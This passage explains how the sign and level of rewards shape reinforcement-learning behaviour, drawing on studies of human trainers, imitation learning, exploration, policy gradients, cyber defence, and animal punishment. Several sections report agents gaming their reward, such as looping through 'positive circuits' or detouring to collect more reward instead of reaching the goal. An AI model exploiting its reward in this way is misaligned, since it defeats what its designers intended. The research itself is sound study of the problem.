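The sign of the reward changes the best behaviour in the corridor that ends but not in the endless one, and the two differ only in what follows the prize. Textbooks treat the end of an episode as a state that leads only to itself and always gives a reward of 0. When designers add a constant to "every" reward, they usually leave out this final state, so its value stays at 0 while the values of the other states change.

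Adding the constant after the episode ends as well fixes this. If the robot keeps earning 1 per step after it reaches the prize, walking there is worth about 109, against 100 for wandering. If each step instead carries a penalty of 3 that continues after the episode ends, the pit is worth −305 and the prize about −291, so the robot again walks to the prize. In principle, the program can add the discounted total of these later rewards, γr/(1 − γ), to the last reward of the episode instead of running for ever.

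Another fix is to make the task continuing by sending the robot back to the start whenever an attempt ends. Ending one attempt is then worth the reward the robot can expect from the next. This suits a robot that will try again, but not one that the pit would destroy.

Engineers also have less experience with continuing tasks. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) describes the behaviour of modern algorithms in these tasks as underexplored compared with their behaviour in episodic tasks. Its continuing tasks include some with resets, where the rewards after a reset still matter, and some where the agent itself controls the resets.

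### Trainers who praise too much

A programmer can choose the sign of a reward, but a person who trains an agent by pressing keys tends to give more praise than criticism. Knox and Stone examined records of 27 people who trained agents to play Tetris and 19 who trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley by rocking back and forth. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the trainers of the eight Tetris agents that could not clear ten lines per game gave more praise than criticism.

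This habit creates what Knox and Stone call positive circuits, which are loops, like the bicycle agent's, whose rewards add up to more than 0. Without discounting, repeating such a loop forever earns more than any finite reward at the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, a circuit that averages 0.5 per step is still worth about 50.

To measure the effect, the researchers built a model of each car trainer's rewards and used it to train new agents at different discount factors. Each agent had 4,000 episodes of up to 400 steps. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 agents reached the step limit in every one of the last 500 episodes, the worst possible result. At 0.99, 18 of them did. Many had driven well early in training and then got worse. The researchers watched five of the agents trained at a discount factor of 1, and all five were going round in circuits. All 19 also collected more of the modelled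 human reward per episode at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, so they had learned to earn reward without reaching the top.

These trainers originally taught agents that considered only the next reward (a discount factor of 0). Knox and Stone point out, here and in an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, that people probably adapt their feedback to the agent they are training. A trainer who saw that praise was keeping the agent from the goal might stop praising it.

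In a second experiment, each person therefore trained an agent with the discount factor under test. The 42 trainers taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells. Some adapted their rewards to the discount factor. At 0, every trainer gave mostly positive reward, whereas at 0.99 and 1 most gave mostly negative reward. One trainer at 0.9 complained that only the punishment key seemed to work. But agents still succeeded less often as the discount factor rose, and in every group the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than all the others. The reward models of 35 trainers contained at least one positive circuit, including half of the models from trainers who gave mostly negative reward.

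### What the continuing task repaired

Knox and Stone then repeated the grid experiment as a continuing task, so the robot could still receive praise after reaching the water. Success became roughly equal at all discount factors below 1, with the highest rate of full success at 0.99. Generous praise no longer harmed the agents' performance, and at discount factors up to 0.9, the more successful agents had received a higher proportion of praise.

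Agents that look far ahead also learned more than a single route to the water. When the researchers blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower discount factors. Short-sighted agents need a reward to guide them at every step, and they had none for the detour. Of the same 19 agents, 18 could also reach the water from all ten cells off the usual path. This second result is weaker evidence because the groups may have had different amounts of practice in those cells.

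Making every reward negative would also avoid positive circuits. Knox and Stone reject this because it works only if every ending is a success. To test this, they added a black pit closer to the start than the water is. If an episode ends at the pit, a trainer who only punishes gives the robot a reason to jump in, just as a step cost of 3 does in the corridor. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a planner that worked through the whole grid, the continuing version did far better than the episodic one at getting the robot to the water ten times.

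In the episodic version with the pit, an agent with a worse planner, which mostly considered cells near its current position, did better than the agent with the thorough planner, probably because it was less able to find the positive circuits. Worse planning can reduce the harm an agent does when it pursues the wrong objective.

Making the task continuing helps less when the agent can't plan well. In the grid without a pit, the worse planner took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water in the continuing task, while the thorough planner took 70. In the car task, the change saved an average of 153 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.99, but agents with lower discount factors still did much better. Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted agents for practical use at the time and left far-sighted agents in continuing tasks to researchers. Their evidence comes from two small tasks,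 but the mechanism follows from arithmetic and should appear wherever an agent can gain reward by repeating a loop and reaching the goal ends that reward.

### Survival bias in imitation

The same fault can arise when no person gives rewards at all. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each action and estimates the probability D that it came from the expert. The agent's reward depends on D, so it earns more when its actions look like the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, noticed that two common formulas for this reward also settle its sign:

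r = −log(1 − D), which is never negative

r = log D, which is never positive

When the discriminator can't tell the agent from the expert, D is 0.5 and the formulas give rewards of about 0.69 and −0.69 per step. With the positive formula, the agent earns a bonus for every step it stays in the episode. This helps a simulated robot learn to hop, because the episode ends when it falls, but it hinders tasks the agent should finish quickly. With the negative formula, a hopping robot gets the most reward by falling over at once.

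Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert goes from A to B and then from B to the goal. An imitator goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator would give this imitator a reward of about 0.69 for each step from A to B, 1.10 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back, which the expert never took. At a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns 2.44, more than the 1.78 earned by a perfect copy of the expert.

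Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call this survival bias, and call the opposite fault termination bias. They worked out how far-sighted an agent must be for survival bias to appear in a simple case. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives R for each expert action and 0 for any other, and the agent is one step from the goal. Finishing earns R. Alternating for ever between a wrong action and a right one earns

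γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²)

This is more than R whenever the discount factor is above about 0.618. At 0.99, it is nearly 50 times as much.

A helpful bias in the reward can also make an imitation method look better than it is. Jena and colleagues fixed D at 0.5, so that the reward contained no information about the expert, and agents trained with the negative formula still learned the simpler tasks. They received a penalty of 0.69 at every step, and reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. A researcher who tested an imitation method only on such tasks might credit the demonstrations for learning that resulted from the step penalty.

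Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by continuing the reward after the episode ends, as in the corridor. Their discriminator also judges the state that follows the end, so it learns whether the expert tends to get there. If the expert finishes quickly, the agent is also rewarded for having finished. Using a formula to add the endless later reward to the last step was much less stable than letting the agent learn the value step by step. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) also notes a practical drawback, which is that engineers must wrap each environment in extra code to supply the additional state.

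Jena and colleagues found a more serious weakness, which appears when an episode can end in several ways. In one of their tasks, the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends when the blue door opens, whether or not the red one is open. The learned reward for having finished is the same in both cases, so an agent can collect it by opening the blue door straight away. In their tests, agents with this repair learned poor policies when some endings were failures, and so did agents with the negative formula.

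They proposed a reward that can take either sign, log D − log(1 − D). With a perfect discriminator, each expert action earns R and any other action earns −R, so the agent gains nothing by looping or ending the episode early. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticised the same formula. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the agent's actions from the expert's, so nearly every reward is negative and the agent learns to end the episode. Both claims can be true because the first assumes a perfect discriminator and the second concerns an agent that has barely begun to learn. The proposed reward did better in the tasks with several endings, though each result averages only three training runs.

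When people's comparisons supply the reward, the designer has to choose its sign, because comparisons show which outcome deserves a higher score but not where zero lies. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) trained agents to fly a simulated jet using judgements about which of two flights was better. They made all the rewards negative for landing, where the end of an episode usually meant success, and positive for two tasks of fixed length, where the sign had no effect on the best behaviour.

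### Whether the sign shows how an agent fares

Tomasik, who takes seriously the possibility that simple learning agents have a little moral importance, argues that the sign of a reward can't settle whether an agent feels pleasure or suffering. Adding 2 to each reward raises the best total for the robot with exactly 20 steps from −10 to 30, but the robot behaves identically. If the change turned its suffering into happiness, its behaviour wouldn't show it. Tomasik allows for odd exceptions, such as a robot that displays its rewards to an engineer who smiles at positive numbers. He quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who observes that a robot with shifted rewards would still yell for help when injured, so the pain would not seem to have gone away.

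In the corridor that ends, a robot's choice shows only how its present rewards compare with the value that the designer gave the end, which is usually 0. A robot that earns 1 per step avoids the prize if the end is worth 0 and walks to it if the reward continues. Tomasik considers whether such choices could locate the zero point, since a robot with negative rewards heads for the nearest exit and one with positive rewards avoids every exit. The zero point would then lie where an agent starts to prefer an experience to nothing. He doubts this because he would still feel pain and pleasure as different if he knew exactly when he would die, and because a simple agent has no concept of death. He adds that an agent can't learn from experience what the end is worth, because it learns nothing afterwards.

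Tomasik finds it more plausible that a bad experience is one the agent tries to escape and to avoid in future. Injury has to work this way, because an agent rewarded for each return to safety would seek out danger in order to come back, which would be another positive circuit. But the distinction between seeking and avoiding is not always clear either. The pole-balancing program would behave the same way whether it was seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one. Depressed people do act differently from happy ones, so behaviour may be better evidence of experience in agents that closely resemble people or other mammals. Tomasik thinks the uncertainty about simpler agents is a reason for caution before running them in vast numbers, even if all their rewards are positive.

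## How rewards and penalties change exploration and learning

Two rewards can have the same best policy but differ greatly in how quickly an agent learns it. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, generated about ten million random rewards for a small grid with a goal and some lava. For about 5,000 of them, the best policy was the one the researchers wanted. They trained an agent on each of these for 10,000 steps and counted how often its preferred action was the right one. The counts varied widely from one reward to another.

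### Estimates that start at zero

Suppose the corridor robot keeps an estimate for each action in each cell. It starts them all at 0, picks the action with the higher estimate and breaks ties at random. The prize of 10 is eight steps away, there is a wall behind the start, and all other steps earn 0. Until the robot first reaches the prize, every estimate stays at 0, so the robot moves at random. It takes 72 steps on average to find the prize. The effect of the prize then spreads back only one cell per attempt, so the robot also moves at random for most of the next attempt.

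With a penalty of 1 per step, the robot instead turns to actions it hasn't tried. If it corrects each estimate by half the error, its estimate for the first action it tries in a cell drops to −0.5, while untried actions stay at 0 and so look better. When it has to cross familiar cells, the estimates there keep falling until it moves on.

Wandering wastes little time in a short corridor, but much more where a single mistake can undo a lot of progress. Earlier researchers had concluded that the time needed to learn from scratch could grow exponentially with the number of states. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple change to the reward or to the starting estimates prevents this in tasks where the agent must reach a goal and every action has a fixed result. According to Sowerby and colleagues' summary of the bounds, learning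 time can grow exponentially with the number of states when the only reward is at the goal, but with a step penalty it grows at most in proportion to |A||S|², where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states.

In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons describe a layout in which step penalties make exploration much faster than choosing at random. From each position, one action leads to the next position, and each of the others leads back to a different earlier one. With ten positions, a robot that chooses at random needs about 700,000 steps on average to get from the first to the last. With step penalties, the number of steps needed in the worst case grows only with the cube of the number of positions, n. No agent that starts without a map can guarantee slower growth, because even the best one may need (n³ − n)/6 steps in this layout, which is 165 for ten positions.

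Even with step penalties, a learner that stores estimates but no map often wastes steps revisiting positions. In another of their layouts, with 101 positions, it can need 62,475 steps to reach the goal. A version that also stores a map, and uses it to take the shortest known route to the next untried action, needs at most 3,974.

Agents learn quickly under step penalties, which is also why Zhou and colleagues keep every reward at or below 0 when they extend their rule for lava and goals to tasks with several levels of progress. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty at each level must be more than ten times the penalty at the level above.

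### What a wrong step costs

The choice of reward still matters once the value estimates are nearly correct, because it affects the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. If the gap is small, a small error in the estimates can make the wrong action look better.

Sowerby and colleagues compared three rewards in a chain of 60 states with a discount factor of 0.95. A reward of 1 at the goal produced an action gap of about 0.0024, a penalty of −1 for every step before the goal produced a gap of about 0.0485, and combining the two produced a gap of about 0.0509.

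These numbers come from one wrong step at the start, where the robot walks into the wall and so reaches the goal one step later. The goal is 59 steps away, and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485. With only the goal reward, the delay lowers the return by 5% of 0.0485, or 0.0024. With only the step penalty, the robot receives one more penalty at the end of the walk, which lowers the return by 0.0485 after discounting. With both, the return falls by the sum of these two amounts. In training, the agent learned about equally fast with the penalty alone and with both, and more slowly with the goal reward alone.

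Part of this is due to scale, because the researchers kept all rewards between −1 and 1. A goal reward of 20 would produce the same action gap as the step penalty. The value of every cell under the step penalty equals its value under a goal reward of 20, minus 20. An agent that starts its estimates at 0 and receives the step penalty is therefore in the same position as one that receives 20 at the goal and starts its estimates at 20. Both agents explore because every cell they visit turns out worse than they expected.

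Adding more rewards along the way didn't always help. When Sowerby and colleagues reduced the penalty from 1 to 0.7 in every third cell, the agent learned more slowly than with the simple combination. It learned faster when the rewards in those cells rose gradually towards the goal.

### Shifting every reward

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, worked out which starting estimates make an agent explore. If an ordinary step earns r, the threshold is r/(1 − γ), the return of an agent that never reaches the goal. An agent whose estimates start above this value lowers its estimate of each action it tries, so it explores systematically. If the estimates start exactly at the threshold, it wanders at random. If they start below it, the actions it has already tried look better than the rest, so it keeps repeating them.

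For a robot whose value estimates start at 0, with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step puts the threshold at −100, so the robot explores. With no step reward, the threshold is 0 and the robot wanders. With a reward of 1 per step, the threshold is 100 and the robot keeps repeating what it has done, even if the prize for finishing is large enough to make finishing the best policy.

In a maze of 400 cells, Matignon and colleagues found that a simulated mouse starting above the threshold reached the cheese sooner in its first attempts than one starting at the threshold. In later attempts, it took longer because it was still exploring. They gave no results for starting below the threshold because the mouse took too long to reach the cheese.

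Designers rarely set the starting estimates of a neural network, which usually begin near 0, but they can easily add a constant to every reward. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding b to every reward has the same effect as lowering every starting estimate by b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, subtracting 0.5 from each reward is like raising every starting estimate by 50. The equivalence assumes that the constant leaves the best policy unchanged, which isn't always true when the agent can end the episode.

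Sun and colleagues tested this in five exploration tasks, including four grid mazes. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward helped a standard value-based agent explore, while a curiosity bonus made the same agent do worse than no bonus. At the start of training, every state is unfamiliar, so the bonus raises all rewards by about the same amount and makes untried actions look poor by comparison. The bonus helped when the researchers subtracted a constant from it so that it was never positive. A negative shift also makes an untried action attractive before the agent takes it, whereas the agent can collect a curiosity bonus only after visiting the new state.

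A positive shift is useful when exploration is impossible, for example when an agent must learn from a fixed set of records. Such an agent can't test an action that the records don't cover, so it can't find out when it has overrated one. Adding a positive constant to the rewards makes those actions look worse and keeps the agent close to what the records support. In the experiments with fixed records, positive shifts improved the results and negative shifts harmed them.

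Sun and colleagues also trained simulated robots using three value networks, each trained on the same rewards shifted by a different constant (−0.5, 0 or 0.5). This method beat the standard algorithm in all five environments, over ten runs each. The researchers have no theory for choosing the size of the shift, so a designer would still have to find it by trial and error.

### Two actions and one preference

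A policy-gradient learner does not have to keep an estimate for each action, but the level of the rewards still affects what it tries next. Suppose an agent has two equally likely actions, worth 1 and 2, and a single adjustable preference for the better one. The gradient is +½ after it tries the better action and −½ after the worse one. If the designer then subtracts 3 from both rewards, the actions are worth −2 and −1. Ignoring the step size, the preference changes as follows.

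| Rewards | After the worse action | After the better action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.25 |
| −2 and −1 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

Subtracting 3 from every reward works like a baseline of 3, so the average update is unchanged. But the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action it just tried when rewards are positive, and less likely when they are negative.

With positive rewards and a step size of 1, there is a 22% chance that the agent starts by trying the worse action three times in a row. Its probability of choosing the better action then falls from 50% to 24%, so it is more likely to keep choosing the worse one. With negative rewards, trying the worse action once raises the probability of choosing the better one to 73%. Trying the better action once lowers it to 38%, but the agent is then more likely to try the worse action next, which raises the probability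 again.

Researchers usually choose baselines to reduce noise in the updates. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found that the level of the baseline also affects the agent's behaviour, even when the amount of noise stays the same. With a low baseline, the agent soon settles on one action, which they call "committal" behaviour. They call the behaviour under a high baseline "non-committal".

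The researchers studied the natural policy gradient, a variant that in effect divides each update by the probability of the action tried. In one test, the three actions were worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent started with a strong preference for the worst. The researchers compared two baselines, one ½ below the baseline that gives the least noisy updates and one ½ above it. Both made the updates equally noisy. With the lower baseline, some of the 15 runs settled on the action worth 0.7. With the higher one, all 15 found the best action, though sometimes more slowly.

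The agent can even get stuck on the wrong action permanently. With two actions worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the action worth 0, and the share was highest at the largest step size. Chung and colleagues prove that, for any fixed baseline below 0, the agent has a positive probability of choosing the wrong action forever. This can happen because each wrong choice makes the next one more likely. For example, if the chance of trying the right action starts at ½ and halves after every wrong choice, the chance of never trying it is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 29%.

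Reducing noise doesn't always prevent this. The researchers construct a problem with three actions in which the least noisy baseline can leave the agent stuck, while a noisier one leads it to the best action with certainty. The agent can get stuck because the least noisy baseline can lie below the reward for the second-best action, so trying that action reinforces it. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later concludes that using the expected reward as a baseline helps the natural policy gradient by making its updates less aggressive, and that the noise is unbounded with or without this baseline.

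These traps are partly due to the algorithm, since Chung and colleagues prove a more favourable result for the ordinary policy gradient in the two-action problem. They also show that the agent reaches the best policy if it keeps trying every action often enough, whichever one it currently prefers.

### The hot stove effect

An agent that moves away from bad results can make a lasting mistake. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Jerker Denrell and James March call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

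Suppose a delivery robot can take a main road, which always earns a reward of 0, or a shortcut, which earns 3 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut is better, with an average reward of 1. The robot starts by estimating the reward for each route at 0, tries the shortcut first, and moves its estimate halfway towards the reward it receives. If that reward is −1, its estimate for the shortcut falls to −0.5. A robot that always picks the route with the higher estimate will then keep taking the main road and never correct its estimate for the shortcut.

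A good first result only postpones this. Two bad results in a row will eventually happen, and they always push the estimate below 0, whatever came before. The robot corrects the opposite error, overrating a road, when it takes that road again. This kind of learning is therefore biased against options whose results vary. Denrell and March add that it is biased against new options that need practice before they produce good results.

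A high starting estimate for the shortcut makes the robot try it more times, but only continued sampling removes the problem. If the robot takes a random road on some trips, it will eventually learn what the shortcut is worth. A step penalty wouldn't help, because once the robot has tried both roads, the penalty lowers their estimates equally.

When a bad result comes from a pit, the designer wants the robot to avoid that place permanently. Permanent avoidance is harmful if the result was bad luck, the robot was still clumsy, or the danger has since gone. Sending the robot down roads at random can correct this, but it is risky if one of them leads to a pit.

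### Five rewards for defending a network

An agent can also stop learning about a whole task from penalties if it learns to avoid them before it learns to do the task well. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to protect simulated computer networks from an attacker that spreads between machines. At each step, the agent could scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. The networks had 2 to 50 machines, with an average of 17.4. Either the attacker or the defender moved first, or the order varied. For each combination of reward, network size and order of play, the researchers trained 25 agents and tested each over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

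They scored the agents by the largest number of compromised machines during each step, including any that the agent restored before the step ended. Lower scores are better, and the scoring method doesn't depend on the reward used in training.

| Reward | Rule at each step | Average number compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | 10.29 |
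| Sparse positive and negative | Both of the above | 2.00 |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 |
| Complex dense negative | The same, plus penalties for most actions | 6.21 |

The last figure may be too low, since the paper's breakdowns by network size and by order of play both average 7.63. With either figure, the dense rewards did far worse than the two best sparse ones. In the largest network, with the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained with each of those two rewards reached the best possible score, and none of the agents trained with dense penalties did. When the order of play varied, agents did much worse with every reward. The combined reward was still the best in that network, but agents trained with it let the attacker compromise about 18 of the 50 machines.

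Bates and colleagues attribute the poor result of the sparse negative reward to a shortage of penalties to learn from. As the agent improves, it loses the whole network less often, so it is penalised less. Their results are consistent with this. When the attacker moved first, agents trained with this reward received an average of 0.0 per episode, rounded to one decimal place, while 9.3 machines were compromised. The agents had almost eliminated the penalty while much of the network was still unprotected.

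Another, simpler fault of the sparse negative reward is that an agent can avoid every penalty by keeping a single machine safe, so even a perfect learner would have no reason to protect the second. This makes the experiment a weak test of penalties in general. An agent that always succeeds also learns nothing more from a reward for success, but by then it is doing the whole task.

### Separating sign from sparsity

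The three reward functions that did badly used only penalties, so the negative sign might have caused the poor results. Bates and colleagues tested this on a network of ten machines. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so the agent received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. They also turned the dense penalty into a dense positive reward of 1 for each safe machine.

Changing the sign of the rewards made little difference. When the attacker moved first, all 25 agents trained with the shifted sparse reward still reached the best score. In the version with decoys, agents trained with the dense positive reward averaged 1.64 compromised machines, compared with 1.82 for the dense negative reward and 0.90 for the sparse positive reward. When the order of play varied, the dense positive reward did slightly worse than the dense negative one. The sparse reward's advantage therefore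 came from rewarding only a fully clean network, not from the sign of the numbers.

When the researchers first tested a wider range of shifts, however, the constant had a large effect on performance. They traced this to the software, which applied a shared limit to the size of updates to the agent's policy and value function. A shift in the rewards moved the true values far from their starting point near 0, so the value function needed large corrections. These used up most of the shared limit, and the policy learned very little. After the researchers gave the two parts separate networks and separate limits, and tuned some other settings, most of the differences disappeared. The largest negative shift still did worse when the order of play varied, averaging 4.98 compromised machines against 2.69 with no shift.

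In this case, estimates that started too high slowed learning instead of encouraging exploration. The same shift that helped the value-based agents of Sun and colleagues can therefore hurt an agent that learns its policy directly. Part of the effect may depend on code details that a designer never looks at.

Bates and colleagues also trained agents in MiniCAGE, a more realistic simulation with 13 machines in three groups. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward again did best on average, but only narrowly, with 1.29 compromised machines against 1.41 for the simulation's standard dense reward. However, their worst episodes were worse than those under the dense reward, and the attacker disrupted the most important server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03. A network owner who cares mainly about that server might prefer the dense reward.

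Agents trained with the standard reward restored machines about 86 times per episode, compared with about 66 for agents trained with the sparse positive reward, even though only the standard reward penalizes restoring. The sparse positive agents kept the attacker out of the central machines, which seems to have reduced the need for restores. But in the simpler simulation, when the attacker moved first, the sparse positive agents restored a machine at every step.

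The researchers don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general. Their simulated attackers follow fixed rules, and they tested only two kinds of dense penalty in the simpler simulation and one in MiniCAGE. They also point out that an untrained agent receives the reward for success almost at once, because each episode begins with the network clean or nearly clean. The corridor robot, by contrast, has to find its prize before it receives a reward.

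## What punishment teaches animals and people

The learning rules in the earlier sections treat a penalty as a negative reward. A prediction error of −4 lowers an estimate by as much as an error of +4 raises it. The psychologist Edward Thorndike at first believed that animals learn in this symmetrical way. His law of effect held that satisfying results strengthen a response and annoying results weaken it. By the early 1930s he had abandoned the claim about annoying results. In his experiments, people guessed the meaning of an unfamiliar word from a list and heard "right" or "wrong". Hearing "right" made them more likely to repeat a guess, but hearing "wrong" barely made them less likely to repeat it. He concluded that punishment acts only indirectly, by making behaviour more variable.

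### When punished behaviour returns

The psychologist William Estes doubted this conclusion. He recalls in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment* (Estes, 1967) that he could not see why evolution would have produced different mechanisms for the two kinds of result, and that Thorndike's punishments had hardly hurt anyone. So in the early 1940s he gave electric shocks to rats that had learned to press a bar for food. The shocks reliably suppressed pressing, and stronger shocks suppressed it for longer.

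But the pressing could come back. In one experiment by Estes, two groups of rats practised pressing for food for one hour and a third group practised for five. Estes then stopped the food for all of them. For the first 40 minutes, every press by the five-hour group and one of the one-hour groups brought a shock. Over the next four days, the rats got neither food nor shocks. The unpunished rats pressed less and less, while the punished rats began pressing again. The punished one-hour group caught up with the unpunished rats, and the five-hour group overtook them. The extra practice may explain why the five-hour group pressed more than the unpunished rats, but it can't explain why the punished one-hour group recovered. If the shocks had simply weakened the habit, pressing would have kept falling.

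Estes first thought this happened because the rat learns to fear the box and the bar, and fear suppresses whatever it was doing. Two further experiments supported this explanation. In one, shocks unrelated to pressing also suppressed it, with a similar recovery afterwards. In the other, punished rats recovered much faster if they first spent two hours in the box with the bar removed, which gave their fear time to fade.

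*Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (Shahan, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) describes another explanation, which Nathan Azrin and William Holz proposed in 1966. In Estes's experiment, shocks came only when there was no food, so a rat could have learned that a shock meant no food. When the shocks stopped, conditions in the box again resembled those in which pressing had produced food. Holz and Azrin had shown in 1961 that a shock can work as a signal. They gave pigeons some sessions in which pecks brought both shocks and occasional food, and others in which pecks brought neither. When they later withheld the food, the pigeons pecked more once the shocks returned. Estes had considered a related explanation, based on how closely the box resembled the one used in training, but rejected it because it predicted more recovery after stronger shocks, and he had found less.

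Punished behaviour does not always return. Solomon (1964) describes four outcomes that raising the intensity of a shock can produce by itself: arousal, temporary suppression, partial suppression and complete suppression. In *Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (1962), rats stopped pressing a bar for food and did not resume for two weeks. When the experimenters then made four of them much hungrier, only one started again. Azrin and Holz added that punishment works best if it is immediate, strong from the start and given every time, and if the animal has another way to earn the food. A review by Church (1963) found that shocks suppress a response more when the response causes them. Thorndike's use of the word "wrong" was therefore a poor test of punishment in general.

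By 1967, Estes had concluded that reward and punishment are symmetrical after all, in that both act on motivation. In his revised theory, pain inhibits the systems that drive an animal to seek food. A signal that warns of shock does suppress pressing a lever for food. But if an animal is pressing to avoid shock, the same signal can make it press more, and punishing an animal for escaping can make it escape more vigorously. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on what was keeping the behaviour going.

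### Why avoidance lasts

Fear can maintain a response long after the punishment has stopped. In *Traumatic Avoidance Learning* (1953), Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne put dogs in a box with two compartments separated by a barrier. A signal came ten seconds before a severe shock, and a dog that jumped the barrier in time avoided the shock. Once the dogs had learned to jump, the experimenters switched off the shock, but the dogs kept jumping for as many as 200 trials.

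A learner that keeps value estimates would do the same. Suppose a dog's estimate for staying is −10, because of the shock, and its estimate for jumping is −1, because of the effort. Jumping looks better, so the dog jumps. The result is −1, as expected, so the prediction error is 0 and neither estimate changes. The shocks have stopped, but the estimate for staying can change only if the dog stays. This is the hot stove effect, though here the fear was once correct. If the dog corrects each estimate by half the error, it has to stay four times before staying looks better than jumping (−5, −2.5, −1.25, −0.6). A dog that stays by accident on one trial in 100 would need about 400 trials.

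Missing information is probably only part of the explanation. On some trials, the experimenters also blocked the way with a glass barrier, so the dogs had to stay and received no shock. Most dogs still jumped once the glass was gone, perhaps because they had learned only that the box was safe with the glass in place. Shocking the dogs for jumping did not work well either, and some jumped faster. Combining the two methods stopped most of them. These shocks were extremely severe, and avoidance has faded sooner in many experiments with milder ones.

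### Learned helplessness

According to *From helplessness to controllability* (2023), two students in Solomon's laboratory, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, accidentally found the opposite problem. They had exposed dogs to 64 pairings of a tone and a shock. When they later put these dogs in a box where jumping a low hurdle would end the shock, most never learned to jump, though untreated dogs learned easily. In the version of the experiment that Overmier and Seligman published in 1967, the dog was strapped in a hammock with electrodes taped to its hind feet, so nothing it did could affect the shock.

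Martin Seligman and Steven Maier then tested whether the shocks themselves or the lack of control caused the failure. One group of dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Each dog in a second group received shocks of the same length as a dog in the first group, but pressing its panel had no effect. A third group received no shocks. The next day, six of the eight dogs without control failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials in the hurdle box. The dogs that had controlled their shocks escaped about as well as those that had received no shocks.

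Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. They reversed this account in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), where they argue that passivity is the default response to long-lasting bad events and that an animal has to learn that it has control. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (2025) still gives the original explanation.

In rats, prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem, and this activity leads to passivity and fear. If the rat can end the shock, part of the prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those neurons. When researchers switched off the prefrontal region while rats were controlling their shocks, the rats later behaved as though they had had no control. Activating the region during uncontrollable shocks protected other rats from becoming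 passive. Experience of controlling shocks also made rats more resistant to the effects of uncontrollable shocks later.

*Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing* notes that people who have heard loud noise they could not stop also become passive, though the brain evidence for the reversal is mainly from rats. In either account, the animal has more than a list of values for particular actions. If a robot received the same penalty for every action in one corridor, its estimates for those actions would all fall equally, but it would learn as fast as before in a new corridor with separate estimates. The dogs, by contrast, carried something general about control from the hammock to the hurdle box.

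### Dogs from different training schools

Ordinary dog training is a milder test of whether punishment has effects beyond the situation where it occurs. Vieira de Castro, Fuchs and colleagues (2020), in *Does training method matter?*, studied 92 pet dogs from seven schools in and around Porto, Portugal. They used video to classify the schools by how often trainers used aversive techniques, such as jerking the leash, shouting, or pulling up a collar until the dog sat. They filmed the dogs in three training sessions, counted signs of stress, and measured the stress hormone cortisol in saliva from 31 of the dogs.

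| Type of school | Share of techniques that were aversive | Dogs | Average lip licks per session | Cortisol after training (µg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based | 0% | 42 | 4.1 | 0.13 |
| Mixed | 22% and 37% | 22 | 17.8 | 0.23 |
| Aversive | 76% and 84% | 28 | 55.9 | 0.26 |

Cortisol at home was about the same in all three groups, at 0.13 to 0.15. After training, it rose significantly more in the aversive group than in the reward group, while the mixed group did not differ significantly from either. The lip-licking result is the most striking, but it is weakened because the first author coded 76% of the videos for these behaviours and knew which school was which.

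The researchers tested 79 of the dogs in an unfamiliar room to look for effects outside training. A bowl on one side always held food, and one on the other side never did. Once a dog had learned this, the researchers placed the bowl at points in between. A dog that runs quickly to an in-between bowl presumably expects food, so researchers call fast dogs optimistic and slow ones pessimistic. Dogs from the aversive schools were slower to reach these in-between bowls than dogs from the reward-based schools.

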